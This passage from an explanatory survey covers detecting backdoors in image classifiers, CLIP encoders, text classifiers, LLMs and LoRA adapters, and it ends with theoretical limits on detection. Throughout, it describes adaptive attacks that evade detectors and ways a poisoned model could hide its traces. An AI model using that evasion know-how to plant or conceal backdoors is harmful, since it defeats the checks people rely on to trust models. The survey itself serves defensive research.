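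These tests used about as many triggered pictures as clean ones, which makes detection look easier than it usually is. In a harder test, only 1% of the pictures were poisoned, and each method could remove up to 10% of the data. DEFUSE caught 93% of the poison from CLIP Backdoor, and the attack stopped working. It caught 73% for BadCLIP, which still succeeded 73% of the time, 44% for SSLBKD, which succeeded 49% of the time, and 39% for BadEncoder, which succeeded 88% of the time. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean pictures, which is more trusted data than most defenders have, raised detection to at least 99.8% in all four cases and cut attack success rates to 0.1% or less.

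DEFUSE also has trouble with clean pictures that are crowded or have no obvious subject. These tend to get low scores, probably because their embeddings contain too little information about what to draw. With a generator fine-tuned on everyday photographs, DEFUSE caught 87% of triggered chest X-rays but also flagged 17% of clean ones. On two collections of aerial photographs, its AUROC was at least 0.95.

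DEFUSE depends on rebuilding the picture from the embedding alone. An earlier detector, DeDe, also gave its decoder parts of the original picture, so the decoder could copy those parts without using the suspect embedding. In an experiment with small traffic signs, DeDe's reconstructions of triggered pictures looked almost like the originals when the trigger was small. Its AUROC fell to 0.82, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

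### Attacks on the reconstruction

Chen, Gui and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker knows the whole detector and adds faint noise to a triggered picture to raise its score. This reduced the AUROC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the perturbed pictures before testing them raised it to 0.90, but the attacker had not prepared for the random noise, so 0.90 may be optimistic.

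It is also unclear whether the backdoor still worked on those pictures. The added noise can raise the score either by fooling DINOv2 or by moving the embedding back towards "ship", and the second would disable the backdoor. The researchers report only the scores, so the attack may have been weaker than it appears from the AUROC.

The second attack added up to 30,000 poisoned pictures, about 3.3% of the total, to the generator's fine-tuning data. It was aimed at teaching the generator to draw a ship from the embedding of a ship picture that contains the trigger. Detection hardly changed. According to the researchers, the generator's earlier training limits what it can learn from so few examples.

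Neither attack retrained the encoder. An attacker who controls the encoder's training could try to move the embedding far enough to change a later classifier's decision, while keeping enough information about the ship for the generator to draw one. An embedding has hundreds of entries, so both may be possible.

### When every word looks alike

The text encoders in image-text models can contain backdoors too. A strange word in a caption can make a backdoored encoder treat the whole caption as "cat", and an image generator that uses the encoder will then draw a cat regardless of what else the caption says. DECREE doesn't handle triggers in text.

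A text encoder splits a caption into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one its own vector. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, found that these vectors become unusually similar when the caption contains a trigger. They measured the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the N tokens:

Sim = (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The similarity was typically around 0.8 in 375 triggered captions, clearly higher than in 375 clean ones. The comparison is within a single caption, so it requires no classes or knowledge of the target.

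The researchers attribute the similarity to attention, the step that computes each token's new vector as a weighted average of vectors from other tokens. If nearly all the weight goes to the trigger, every token receives nearly the same vector. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar concentration in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, when the trigger is present. On clean text the attention looks normal, so a defender without a trigger won't see the pattern.

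Clean captions also have concentrated attention, with most of the weight going to a special token that marks the start of the text, so concentration can't be the whole explanation. The difference seems to be how much that token contributes. Suppose each token takes 90% of its new vector from one shared token and 10% from its own content, and the content vectors are at right angles to each other and to the shared vector. If the shared vector is as long as the content vectors, two tokens have a similarity of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99. If it is only a tenth as long, the similarity is 0.0081/(0.0081 + 0.01), or 0.45. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that tokens are more similar to each other in triggered captions, but their proof assumes this kind of difference between the start token and the trigger.

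### Recovering the trigger's effect without its words

Their detector, AMDET, is a model-level test. It inserts an artificial vector v just after the start token in about 4,000 ordinary captions and adjusts v by gradient descent. The vector needn't correspond to any real word, which avoids a search through every possible phrase. The adjustment has three aims:

- make the tokens in each caption similar to one another
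- make the caption's embedding differ from what it was without v
- make the embedding differ from the one that a trusted earlier model, such as the official CLIP, gives for the same input

The search also succeeds on clean models. In the official CLIP encoder, which has no planted backdoor, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found vectors that made an image generator draw nearly the same picture for any caption. Neural Cleanse has the same problem with clean classes that are easy to reach. AMDET therefore makes small changes to v and measures how the loss changes. In backdoored models, the loss usually rises smoothly in every direction from v, while in clean models it changes irregularly. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of its curvature measurements are positive.

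Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 clean models and 1,800 backdoored ones with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. It found 91% of the backdoored models for CLIP and 96% for LongCLIP, a variant for longer text. The precision they report implies that it also flagged about 13% of the clean models in each group, a high rate for screening a public collection. For SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective, it flagged no clean models but missed 21% of the backdoored ones. The overall F1 score was 89.9%.

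The researchers describe AMDET as needing no knowledge of the training data, trigger, target or later use, but it needs a trusted earlier model for comparison and detected nothing without one. The official CLIP can serve as that model when testing a fine-tuned version, but there may be no suitable model for testing one trained from scratch.

In the adaptive test, the attacker added a training penalty on the similarity among tokens. The attack success rate stayed at least 97.5%, and AMDET still found at least 96% of the backdoored models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the penalty reduced the similarity. If the similarity barely fell, the test shows only that this penalty was too weak. They also didn't test an attacker trying to make the loss surface irregular, and they considered only fixed triggers that work in every caption.

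### Searching through words

Some language models sort text into fixed classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Finding a trigger is still harder than with pictures, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens.

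Some methods build triggers one token at a time instead of trying every combination. *CSO-LLM* (2026) ranks all single tokens by how well they produce a suspected class, keeps the best few, tries adding another token to each, and stops when longer candidates no longer help much. Keeping 100 candidates would mean trying about 3 million pairs instead of 900 million. But the search might discard a trigger whose words have an effect only in combination, since none of them would rank highly alone.

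Ordinary words cause false alarms too, because a word like "terrible" pushes most reviews towards "negative" even in a model with no backdoor. To rule out such words, Li, Yang and colleagues measure the cosine similarity between a candidate trigger's activations and those of clean texts from the target class. High similarity counts against the candidate, as it does in class subspace orthogonalization for image classifiers.

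### How intensively the attacker trains the backdoor

How a backdoor gets into a text classifier can affect detection as much as the trigger does. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors that had done well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger by gradient descent on token vectors. The third, a meta classifier, learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones using simple statistics of each layer's weights. On 140 models from a standard benchmark, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the meta classifier each detected 69%.

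The researchers then trained their own backdoored classifiers at three intensities. Moderate training resembled the standard benchmarks. Conservative training used less poisoned data and smaller updates, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training used larger updates and ran much longer. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and the tasks were classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech.

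Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative training made detection harder than moderate training in 12 of them, and aggressive training also did so in 12. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models fell from 100% to 0%. In some of the other comparisons, detection could hardly get worse, because PICCOLO already missed nearly all the moderately trained film-review models.

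Conservative and aggressive training defeat a trigger search in different ways. After conservative training, gradients still lead towards the real trigger, but its loss is high, so the search could find it and still reject it. In one example, the loss was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. After aggressive training, the trigger works extremely well but nearby patterns don't, so the search has no gradient to follow. The large weight changes also make the model look different from those the meta classifier was trained on.

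Heavier poisoning made backdoors in image classifiers easier for MMBD to find, but aggressive training mostly made backdoors harder to find for DBS, which has to find the trigger before it can measure anything. Yan, Mo and colleagues tested only one model design, RoBERTa, so the results may differ for larger models. All their backdoored models classified clean text with at least 91% accuracy, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal which kind of training an attacker had used.

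### Reconstructing triggers in models that write text

A backdoor in a model that writes text could target almost any output, such as an insult, a line of insecure code or an answer that the model should have refused, so there is no fixed set of targets to compare. Comparing the model's internal representations with normal ones may not help either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request moved the request's representation close to those of harmless requests. A defender who looks for prompts whose representations are far from those of harmless ones would miss these requests.

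*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own output to find the trigger. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that this includes poisoned examples. Their scanner gets the model to generate text that may contain such examples, looks for recurring phrases, and tests each one as a possible trigger.

The scanner ranks candidate triggers by their effect on the model. When a real trigger is present, the model's output becomes much less random, which is also the sign STRIP uses to detect backdoors in image classifiers. The model's attention also changes, forming what The Hacker News (2026) describes as a "double triangle" pattern, in which the model processes the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Neither sign requires a list of targets. According to AI News, a competing scanner, ICLScan,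 needed full knowledge of the behaviour it was meant to detect.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. In a harder test, where backdoors made six models write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use.

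The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model can memorise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by a way of writing, an obsessive interest in a fictional world such as Harry Potter's. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, which isn't obsessive enough to activate the backdoor. A scanner that looks for recurring phrases would have found none related to the backdoor in these texts, though the experiment tested only simple random sampling, not the complete scanner.

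In the study of harmful requests, words other than the original trigger also activated the backdoor, so a defender's search could succeed by finding any of them. An attacker can make this harder by training the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the defender knows the bad behaviour but not what triggers it. They considered triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their method learns a vector that produces the behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compares this vector with features whose meaning is known. The closest features should describe the trigger. The method worked on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. One possible reason is that many vectors can produce the same behaviour, and most of them needn't resemble the trigger.

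### Screening adapters by their weights

A defender can avoid the search for triggers and targets by examining the weights alone. This is most practical for LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons that change a language model's behaviour without changing the original model. People share them through sites such as Hugging Face, and running thousands of them on test prompts would be slow. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two much thinner matrices:

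ΔW = BA

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expect a backdoor to be visible in the weight change ΔW because a rule like "when this word appears, write that" is simple. It should need only a few directions, whereas learning to answer questions or write code should need more. The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of ΔW give the strength of the change along each direction. The first direction has 80% of the total if the values are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

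The detector computes five numbers from ΔW for each of the four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, the largest singular value's share of the total, the entropy of all the shares, and how heavy-tailed the entries are. A logistic regression turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

For each of three model families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), the researchers fitted the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, then tested it on 50 of each. It classified them all correctly. No single statistic would have been enough in every family. Tail heaviness had an average AUROC of 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma, where entropy did best with 0.82. Clean and poisoned adapters were also much harder to tell apart in early layers.

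The test behind the perfect score used the same two kinds of trigger as the training set, a rare token and the phrase "Important update:", so it doesn't show how the detector would do on a new kind. Fifty clean adapters are also too few to measure the low false positive rates that a large site would need. And a defender needs a new set of labelled adapters, including poisoned ones, for every model family.

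Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume a non-adaptive attacker, who doesn't know about the detector or doesn't try to evade it. An attacker trying to evade the detector could train the adapter to spread the malicious change over more directions and matrices. The researchers expect this to weaken the backdoor somewhat, but didn't test how much.

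## Does a backdoor hidden from one test leave traces elsewhere?

A backdoor hidden from one test usually leaves traces elsewhere. Tajalli and colleagues measured the traces that ten attacks on image classifiers leave in the images, the embeddings and the parameters. Across four datasets and three types of network, no attack left the smallest traces in all three places, so one test may catch a backdoor that another misses. Most of these measurements require the trigger or a list of the poisoned samples, so they show where a defender could look but are not detectors themselves.

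### Measuring the traces

One way to measure how much a trigger changes a picture is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixel values of the clean and triggered versions. Another is the largest change to any single pixel. The two measures can rank triggers differently. On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch has a lower mean squared error than Blend (0.003 versus 0.008) because it leaves most of the picture untouched, but its largest pixel change is greater (about 0.81 versus 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1).

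Tajalli and colleagues use the silhouette score to compare the embeddings of poisoned and clean training samples. They also measure how far the embeddings of test images with the trigger shift along the directions that distinguish the classes.

The parameter measures look at single channels. Trigger-activated change (TAC) is the average change in a channel's output when the trigger is added to a picture:

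TACₖ = average over clean pictures x of ‖aₖ(T(x)) − aₖ(x)‖

where aₖ is the output of channel k and T adds the trigger. The other measure, UCLC, is an upper limit on how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. If UCLC is 6, the channel's output changes by at most six times as much as its input. It is the only measure in the study that a defender can compute from the weights alone.

### What the older measures miss

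The silhouette score treats all poisoned samples as one group. WaNet's poisoned samples split up by original class, with warped ships in one place and warped dogs in another. This lowers the score, so the backdoor can look well hidden even if every subgroup is some way from the clean samples. The class-specific Davies–Bouldin index (CDBI) compares each subgroup with the target class separately:

CDBI = average over original classes p of (Sₜ + Sₚ) / Mₜₚ

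Sₜ is the average distance of the target class's clean samples from their centre, Sₚ is the same measure for subgroup p, and Mₜₚ is the distance between the two centres. If both groups have a spread of 2, CDBI is 0.5 when their centres are 8 apart and 4 when they are 1 apart. A high value therefore means the backdoor is well hidden. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, WaNet looks better hidden than Blend by the silhouette score (0.38 against 0.47, where lower is better hidden) but worse hidden by CDBI (0.64 against 0.74).

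Such reversals are uncommon, as the two measures produce very similar rankings overall. Tajalli and colleagues compute both measures on t-SNE maps, which is a weakness because t-SNE distorts distances. On CIFAR-10, the CDBI rankings from these maps and from the raw embeddings had a correlation of only 0.52.

The second new measure combines TAC and UCLC. A channel can amplify changes strongly without responding to the trigger, or respond to the trigger without affecting the output much. The TAC-UCLC product (TUP) is high only for channels that do both:

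TUPₖ = (TACₖ in the backdoored network / TACₖ in a clean network) × UCLCₖ

Dividing by the clean network's TAC corrects for large triggers, which would disturb any network.

TUP can also miss a backdoor concentrated in a single channel. DFBA's single-channel backdoor has a TAC of 413 on CIFAR-10, while no other attack exceeds 15. Yet its TUP is 10.2, lower than the 16.2 of BadNets at 5% poisoning. The published TUP is an average over the channels of the last convolutional layer, which hides a single extreme value. For example, if one channel scores 1,000 and the other 511 score 2, the average is about 4.

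### Which attacks hide where

The table gives the average size of each attack's traces, on a scale from 0 (the smallest in the study) to 1 (the largest).

| Attack | Trigger | Pictures | Embeddings | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Blend | Blended image | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| WaNet | Warping | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Bpp | Fewer colours | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
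| Adaptive-Patch | Several patches | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Adaptive-Blend | Blended image | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Grond (clean-label) | Optimised pattern | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| DFST | Style filter | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| DFBA | Patch | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

Several attacks are best hidden where their designers tried to hide them. Bpp barely changes the picture but is among the most visible attacks in the embeddings and parameters. The adaptive attacks leave little trace in the embeddings, and Grond leaves little trace in the parameters, as intended. Grond is also the most balanced attack across pictures, embeddings and parameters, although its traces in the pictures are close to average.

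Grond may lower UCLC too far. Its highest UCLC on CIFAR-10 was 3.6 or less, compared with 6.1 for a clean network, and a two-sided test like BARBIE's might flag such a low value. The evidence is thin, however, because the comparison includes only one clean network per dataset, and on Tiny ImageNet Grond's value was slightly higher than the clean network's.

Where a defender looks also matters for the adaptive attacks, whose triggers are weaker in the training data than in use. On CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch's full trigger has ten times the mean squared error of its training version. Tajalli and colleagues retrained this attack and Grond to get 15 networks for each. The silhouette score for Adaptive-Patch never exceeded 0.20, while the lowest score among 28 networks with four other attacks was 0.37. This supports Qi and colleagues' finding that the attack mixes poisoned training samples with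 clean ones.

Adaptive-Patch overlapped with the other attacks in how much the triggered test pictures shifted. One reason may be the stronger trigger. The measure may also partly reflect whether the backdoor works, since a picture of a ship must shift along the directions that distinguish the classes to reach the "truck" side of the decision boundary.

### How far the measures agree

To find out whether one measure can stand in for another, Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 combinations of attack, dataset and poisoning rate by each measure. They then calculated the correlations between the rankings:

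| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two for pictures | 0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Two for embeddings | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Two for parameters | 0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Pictures and embeddings | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Pictures and parameters | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Embeddings and parameters | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

A small trace in the picture is weak evidence about the traces inside the network. Picture and parameter measures are negatively correlated, which suggests a trade-off, but the interval includes zero, so ten attacks aren't enough to establish one. The measures within each group agree partly because a few are calculated from others. Leaving those few out reduces the gap between the average correlation within a group and the average across groups from 0.50 to 0.35, which is still clearly above zero.

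Tajalli and colleagues also compared the measures with the results of ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, after adjusting for the dataset and for how well each attack worked. The results were mostly related to the picture measures for defences that reconstruct triggers, the embedding measures for those that look for poisoned samples, and the parameter measures for those that repair networks. No measure predicted the results of every defence. An attack that evades one defence may therefore have hidden only the trace that defence uses.

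Attacks that hide in the embeddings often fail against defences that work on the parameters. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 earlier attacks against nine methods that repair a network by removing suspicious channels or training it further. On CIFAR-10, each attack's success rate fell below 60% against at least one method. Adaptive-Blend still succeeded 99.6% of the time after a method that removes channels with a high UCLC, but only 1.2% of the time after one that retrains the network on clean pictures. Clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Grond, an attack introduced in the same study, succeeded at least 80% of the time against all nine methods when 5% of the data was poisoned. These tests measured repair, and a repair method can remove a backdoor without determining that there was one.

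### Why a failed attack isn't a hidden one

A trigger that has no effect leaves the embeddings and the channels almost unchanged, so a failed backdoor looks perfectly hidden. This matters most for the adaptive attacks, whose success rates vary enormously:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
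| Adaptive-Patch | 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |

Adaptive-Patch worked well in one of the eight cases, on CIFAR-10, where it had a success rate of at least 80% on 13 of the 15 networks. A paper that tested it only on CIFAR-10 would make it look far more dangerous than one that tested it on the other three datasets. More poison doesn't always make an attack stronger, since both attacks became weaker on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate.

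Even the same attack on the same dataset can give different results. Xu and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate for Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, while Tajalli and colleagues measured 53.9% with the same type of network. Results can also vary by chance between training runs. Across five runs of WaNet on CIFAR-10, the success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and the two weakest backdoors also left smaller traces.

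When Tajalli and colleagues excluded every case with a success rate below 60%, 61 of the 76 cases remained, and the attack with the smallest traces in each place stayed the same. With a cutoff of 80%, Adaptive-Patch and Grond had only one case left each.

Failed attacks have the opposite effect on tests of detectors, making the detectors look worse than they are. A detector that found all 61 working backdoors and none of the 15 others would have a detection rate of only 80%. But any cutoff for what counts as a working backdoor is somewhat arbitrary, and one that works 40% of the time could still cause accidents at junctions. It is therefore better to report results by attack success rate than to discard the weaker attacks.

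### Reading a classifier's last layer

If traces remain in the parameters, a defender could look for them there without any pictures. DFBScanner, from Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examines only the last layer. Suppose a clean picture has the embedding f and the trigger shifts it by δ. The target class t then beats another class j if

(wₜ − wⱼ) · f + (wₜ − wⱼ) · δ + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

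where w and b are the classes' weights and biases, the constants added to their scores. For a stop sign and the target "speed limit", the first term is negative, so the other two have to outweigh it. If the attacker keeps δ small to hide the triggered embeddings, the network can compensate by responding more strongly in the direction of δ or by raising the target class's bias.

The change can take several forms. In one network with a Blend backdoor, the target class's weights were ordinary on average, but its bias was the largest of all the classes. Yu and colleagues therefore combine several indicators and use cosine similarity to compare the resulting scores with those expected from clean networks. Their detector, DFBScanner, detected 97.2% of more than 5,000 backdoored networks spanning 20 kinds of trigger, with a false positive rate of 0.95%, and took about a millisecond per network.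 The earlier detectors they tested found at most about 64%.

But the inequality doesn't guarantee a trace in the last layer, because the earlier layers can also satisfy it by producing a larger δ in a direction the existing weights already favour. A clean class with many more training pictures than the others might also end up with an unusually large bias.

Weight tests work less well on some other types of network. TAC and UCLC are defined for convolutional channels, which vision transformers don't have. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) checks whether the weights of the early layers align unusually well with one class, but finds no clear sign of a backdoor for one attack, TrojanNN. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which the defender had reference models, and the traces became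 statistically insignificant on large models. The promising results for LoRA adapters fit this pattern, because an adapter is small and the detector learned from labelled examples.

### Comparing with networks known to be clean

A defender who knows how a network should have been trained can train clean copies and measure how much the suspect network differs from them. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer of a training service, supplies the data and training instructions, and tests the network it gets back for a backdoor.

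They look for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is an unrelated kind of natural picture instead of a pattern. For example, a provider might add pictures of fruit labelled "horse" to the training data. These backdoors have no small patch to recover, and a detector that searches for small triggers did no better than guessing in most of their tests.

The authority trains 14 clean networks and 14 with semantic backdoors it chooses. To compare two networks on a picture, it computes the cosine distance between their lists of class scores, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. The standard deviation of these distances over a set of pictures was usually the best summary. That makes sense if a backdoored network gives nearly the same scores as a clean one on most pictures and very different scores on a few. The suspect's score is its median distance from the clean networks, and the authority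 sets the threshold that best separates its two groups. Berta and colleagues measure accuracy with Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

With ordinary test pictures, J was 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with 26 of 28 networks classified correctly on each. J rose to 1 on both when the authority asked for adversarial training, which trains a network on slightly altered pictures to make it harder to fool. With only 28 networks, a perfect result is still compatible with a true J of about 0.8. The choice of pictures affected J in a test with faces and ordinary training, where it was 0.50 with test pictures and 0.71 with training pictures.

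Berta and colleagues then gave the provider full knowledge of the test. The provider first trains a clean network, then trains a backdoored one with a penalty on the cosine distance between the two on clean pictures. Unlike the adaptive attacks on BARBIE, this penalty directly targets the quantity that the test measures. In the final test, 15 of the 25 backdoored networks were trained this way, and J fell to 0.48 with ordinary test pictures, even with 180 reference networks.

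Testing with generated pictures worked better, with a J of 0.72, or about 43 of 50 networks classified correctly. Much as in class subspace orthogonalization, the authority searches for pictures that the suspect confidently assigns to a class but whose embeddings differ from those of the class's clean examples. For the network with fruit labelled "horse", the search produced fruit-like pictures. The provider's penalty applied only to clean pictures, so a penalty that also covered pictures the search is likely to generate might hide the backdoor better.

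This test takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse its reference networks while the task stays secret. The authority can't use it on a provider that trains with private data. Any departure from the instructions can increase the distance, so the test can also flag a provider that inserted no backdoor but stopped training early to cut costs. A customer might still want to know about that.

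### What a fair test of a detector has to vary

Many published evaluations use too narrow a range of datasets and attacks. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, about 20% used the full ImageNet, and only nine papers reported how well the attacks were hidden. BadNets and Blend were the most common attacks. In the review's own experiments, Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN detected working BadNets backdoors but missed working Narcissus ones, so testing more patch attacks would have revealed little about how the detectors handle other triggers. Evaluations are more informative when they include attacks that hide in different places, such as Bpp, Adaptive-Blend and Grond.

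A defence can work on one dataset and fail on another. Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences, and Metasift was the only one that both stopped the attacks and preserved accuracy on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was about 13%, even when none of the data was poisoned. They ran every defence with its default settings. Tuning would probably have improved some of the results, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune for it.

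The poisoning rate and training settings should vary too, and in combination. Yan and colleagues point out that standard benchmarks use settings that make backdoors effective and quick to train. A real attacker trains once, needs only a backdoor that works well enough, and can choose the remaining settings to avoid detection.

Clean networks need to be trained with as much variety as backdoored ones, because a detector may otherwise learn to recognise unusual training. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) randomises the poisoning rate and the trigger's pattern, size and position. It also trains its clean models with random learning rates, batch sizes and seeds. However, it has only 18 clean models for each combination of dataset and network, so a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate as high as 15%.

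When Tajalli and colleagues retrained four attacks with different random seeds, the UCLC rankings from different runs had an average correlation of about zero. A comparison of one network per attack is therefore weak evidence that one attack has a lower UCLC than another. Abad and colleagues found similar instability in defences. Over ten runs against BadNets, the attack success rate remaining after the defence varied widely for more than half of the methods.

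About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Testing against such an attacker is informative only if the attack targets the score that the detector uses and the backdoor still works afterwards. Berta and colleagues' final test excluded networks whose backdoors worked less than 25% of the time, because a provider who penalises the distance heavily enough can end up with a network that passes because its backdoor hardly works.

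## Is there a limit that no detection test can pass?

Adaptive-Blend evades SPECTRE but not MMBD with class subspace orthogonalization, so one test's failure gives little reason to expect that others will fail. A stronger claim would be that every test using a certain kind of evidence must fail, or that every test fast enough to run must fail.

Statistics can settle the claim about one kind of evidence. Suppose a test sees only an input's embedding in one layer. Let P be the distribution of clean embeddings and Q the distribution of triggered ones. For any rule the test might use,

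detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of embeddings. If TV is 0.1, a test with a false positive rate of 5% catches at most 15% of triggered inputs. If TV is 0, no such test can beat picking inputs at random. More computing power wouldn't help, but looking at another layer or at the weights might.

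The claim about fast tests is about how much computation detection takes. Someone could prove that an encrypted message isn't random by trying every key, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe. Similarly, a backdoor could leave evidence that would take any defender too long to find.

### What a false-positive guarantee covers

*A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) treats query screening as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that a query comes from the clean distribution. The alternative is only that it doesn't, because the defender doesn't know what triggered queries look like.

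The defender scores n clean inputs and chooses the threshold λ so that

F(λ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where F(λ) is the share of clean scores up to λ. The false positive rate is then at most α, except with probability δ. With 1,000 clean inputs and both α and δ at 5%, the square root is 0.043. The threshold is therefore at the 99.3rd percentile of the clean scores instead of the 95th. This margin allows for an unrepresentative clean sample, but it also makes the test miss more triggered inputs.

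With 500 clean inputs, the square root is 0.061, which is larger than α, so the theorem no longer applies. The method then uses the highest clean score as its threshold. But by direct calculation, the false positive rate of that threshold is below 1% with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

The guarantee requires future clean queries to come from the same distribution as the clean set, so it could fail if a camera starts working at night. It also covers only the average over all clean queries. With ten equally common classes, a test that rejects 5% of clean pictures overall could reject half of those in one class. The theorem also requires independent clean scores, but the practical version estimates its mean and covariance from the same inputs that set the threshold. Using separate inputs for the two steps would fix this.

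None of this guarantees that the test detects anything. The theorem holds for any suitable score, so a detector that scored queries at random would still stay within the guaranteed limit on false alarms, but it would miss nearly every trigger.

### What the best possible test needs to know

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics describes the test with the highest detection rate for a given false positive rate. This test flags the inputs that are most probable under the triggered distribution relative to the clean one. To run it, the defender must know both distributions.

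Xian and colleagues work out this rule for a simple case. Clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the classifier is linear, and the trigger adds a fixed vector γ whose length the defender knows. If the attacker has also chosen the best classifier for the attack, only one γ fits it, so the defender can work out the trigger. The best score for an input z then depends on

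zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ) = 2γᵀΣ⁻¹z − γᵀΣ⁻¹γ

The last term is the same for every input, so the best test measures z along a single direction and ignores its distance from the clean inputs. The earlier example with 512 coordinates showed how large the difference between these two measurements can be.

Defenders don't know γ in practice, so Xian and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance between a query's embedding and the clean mean, with a correction that stabilizes the covariance estimate. This distance doesn't use the direction that made the original rule optimal, so the proof no longer applies. The test still did well on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was at least 0.92 for all ten attacks. On German traffic signs, its false positive rate stayed within the guaranteed limit for every attack, but its AUROC was only 0.71 for TaCT and 0.76 for SIG, a clean-label attack.

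Xian and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove a detection rate without some assumption about triggered inputs. Without one, triggered inputs could have the same distribution as clean inputs in whatever the test measures.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves limits that apply to all efficient tests, including those not yet invented. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The defender in the paper has to decide whether a classifier contains a backdoor without having seen a triggered input.

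The black-box result applies to any classifier. If the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers disagree. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A defender who can read the weights may still notice the backdoor, because the construction is not designed to hide it there.

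The white-box result is much stronger because it holds even when the defender also has the weights and the training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer, where the first-layer weights are random and the last layer learns from data. For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, it assumes that it is hard to find a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph.

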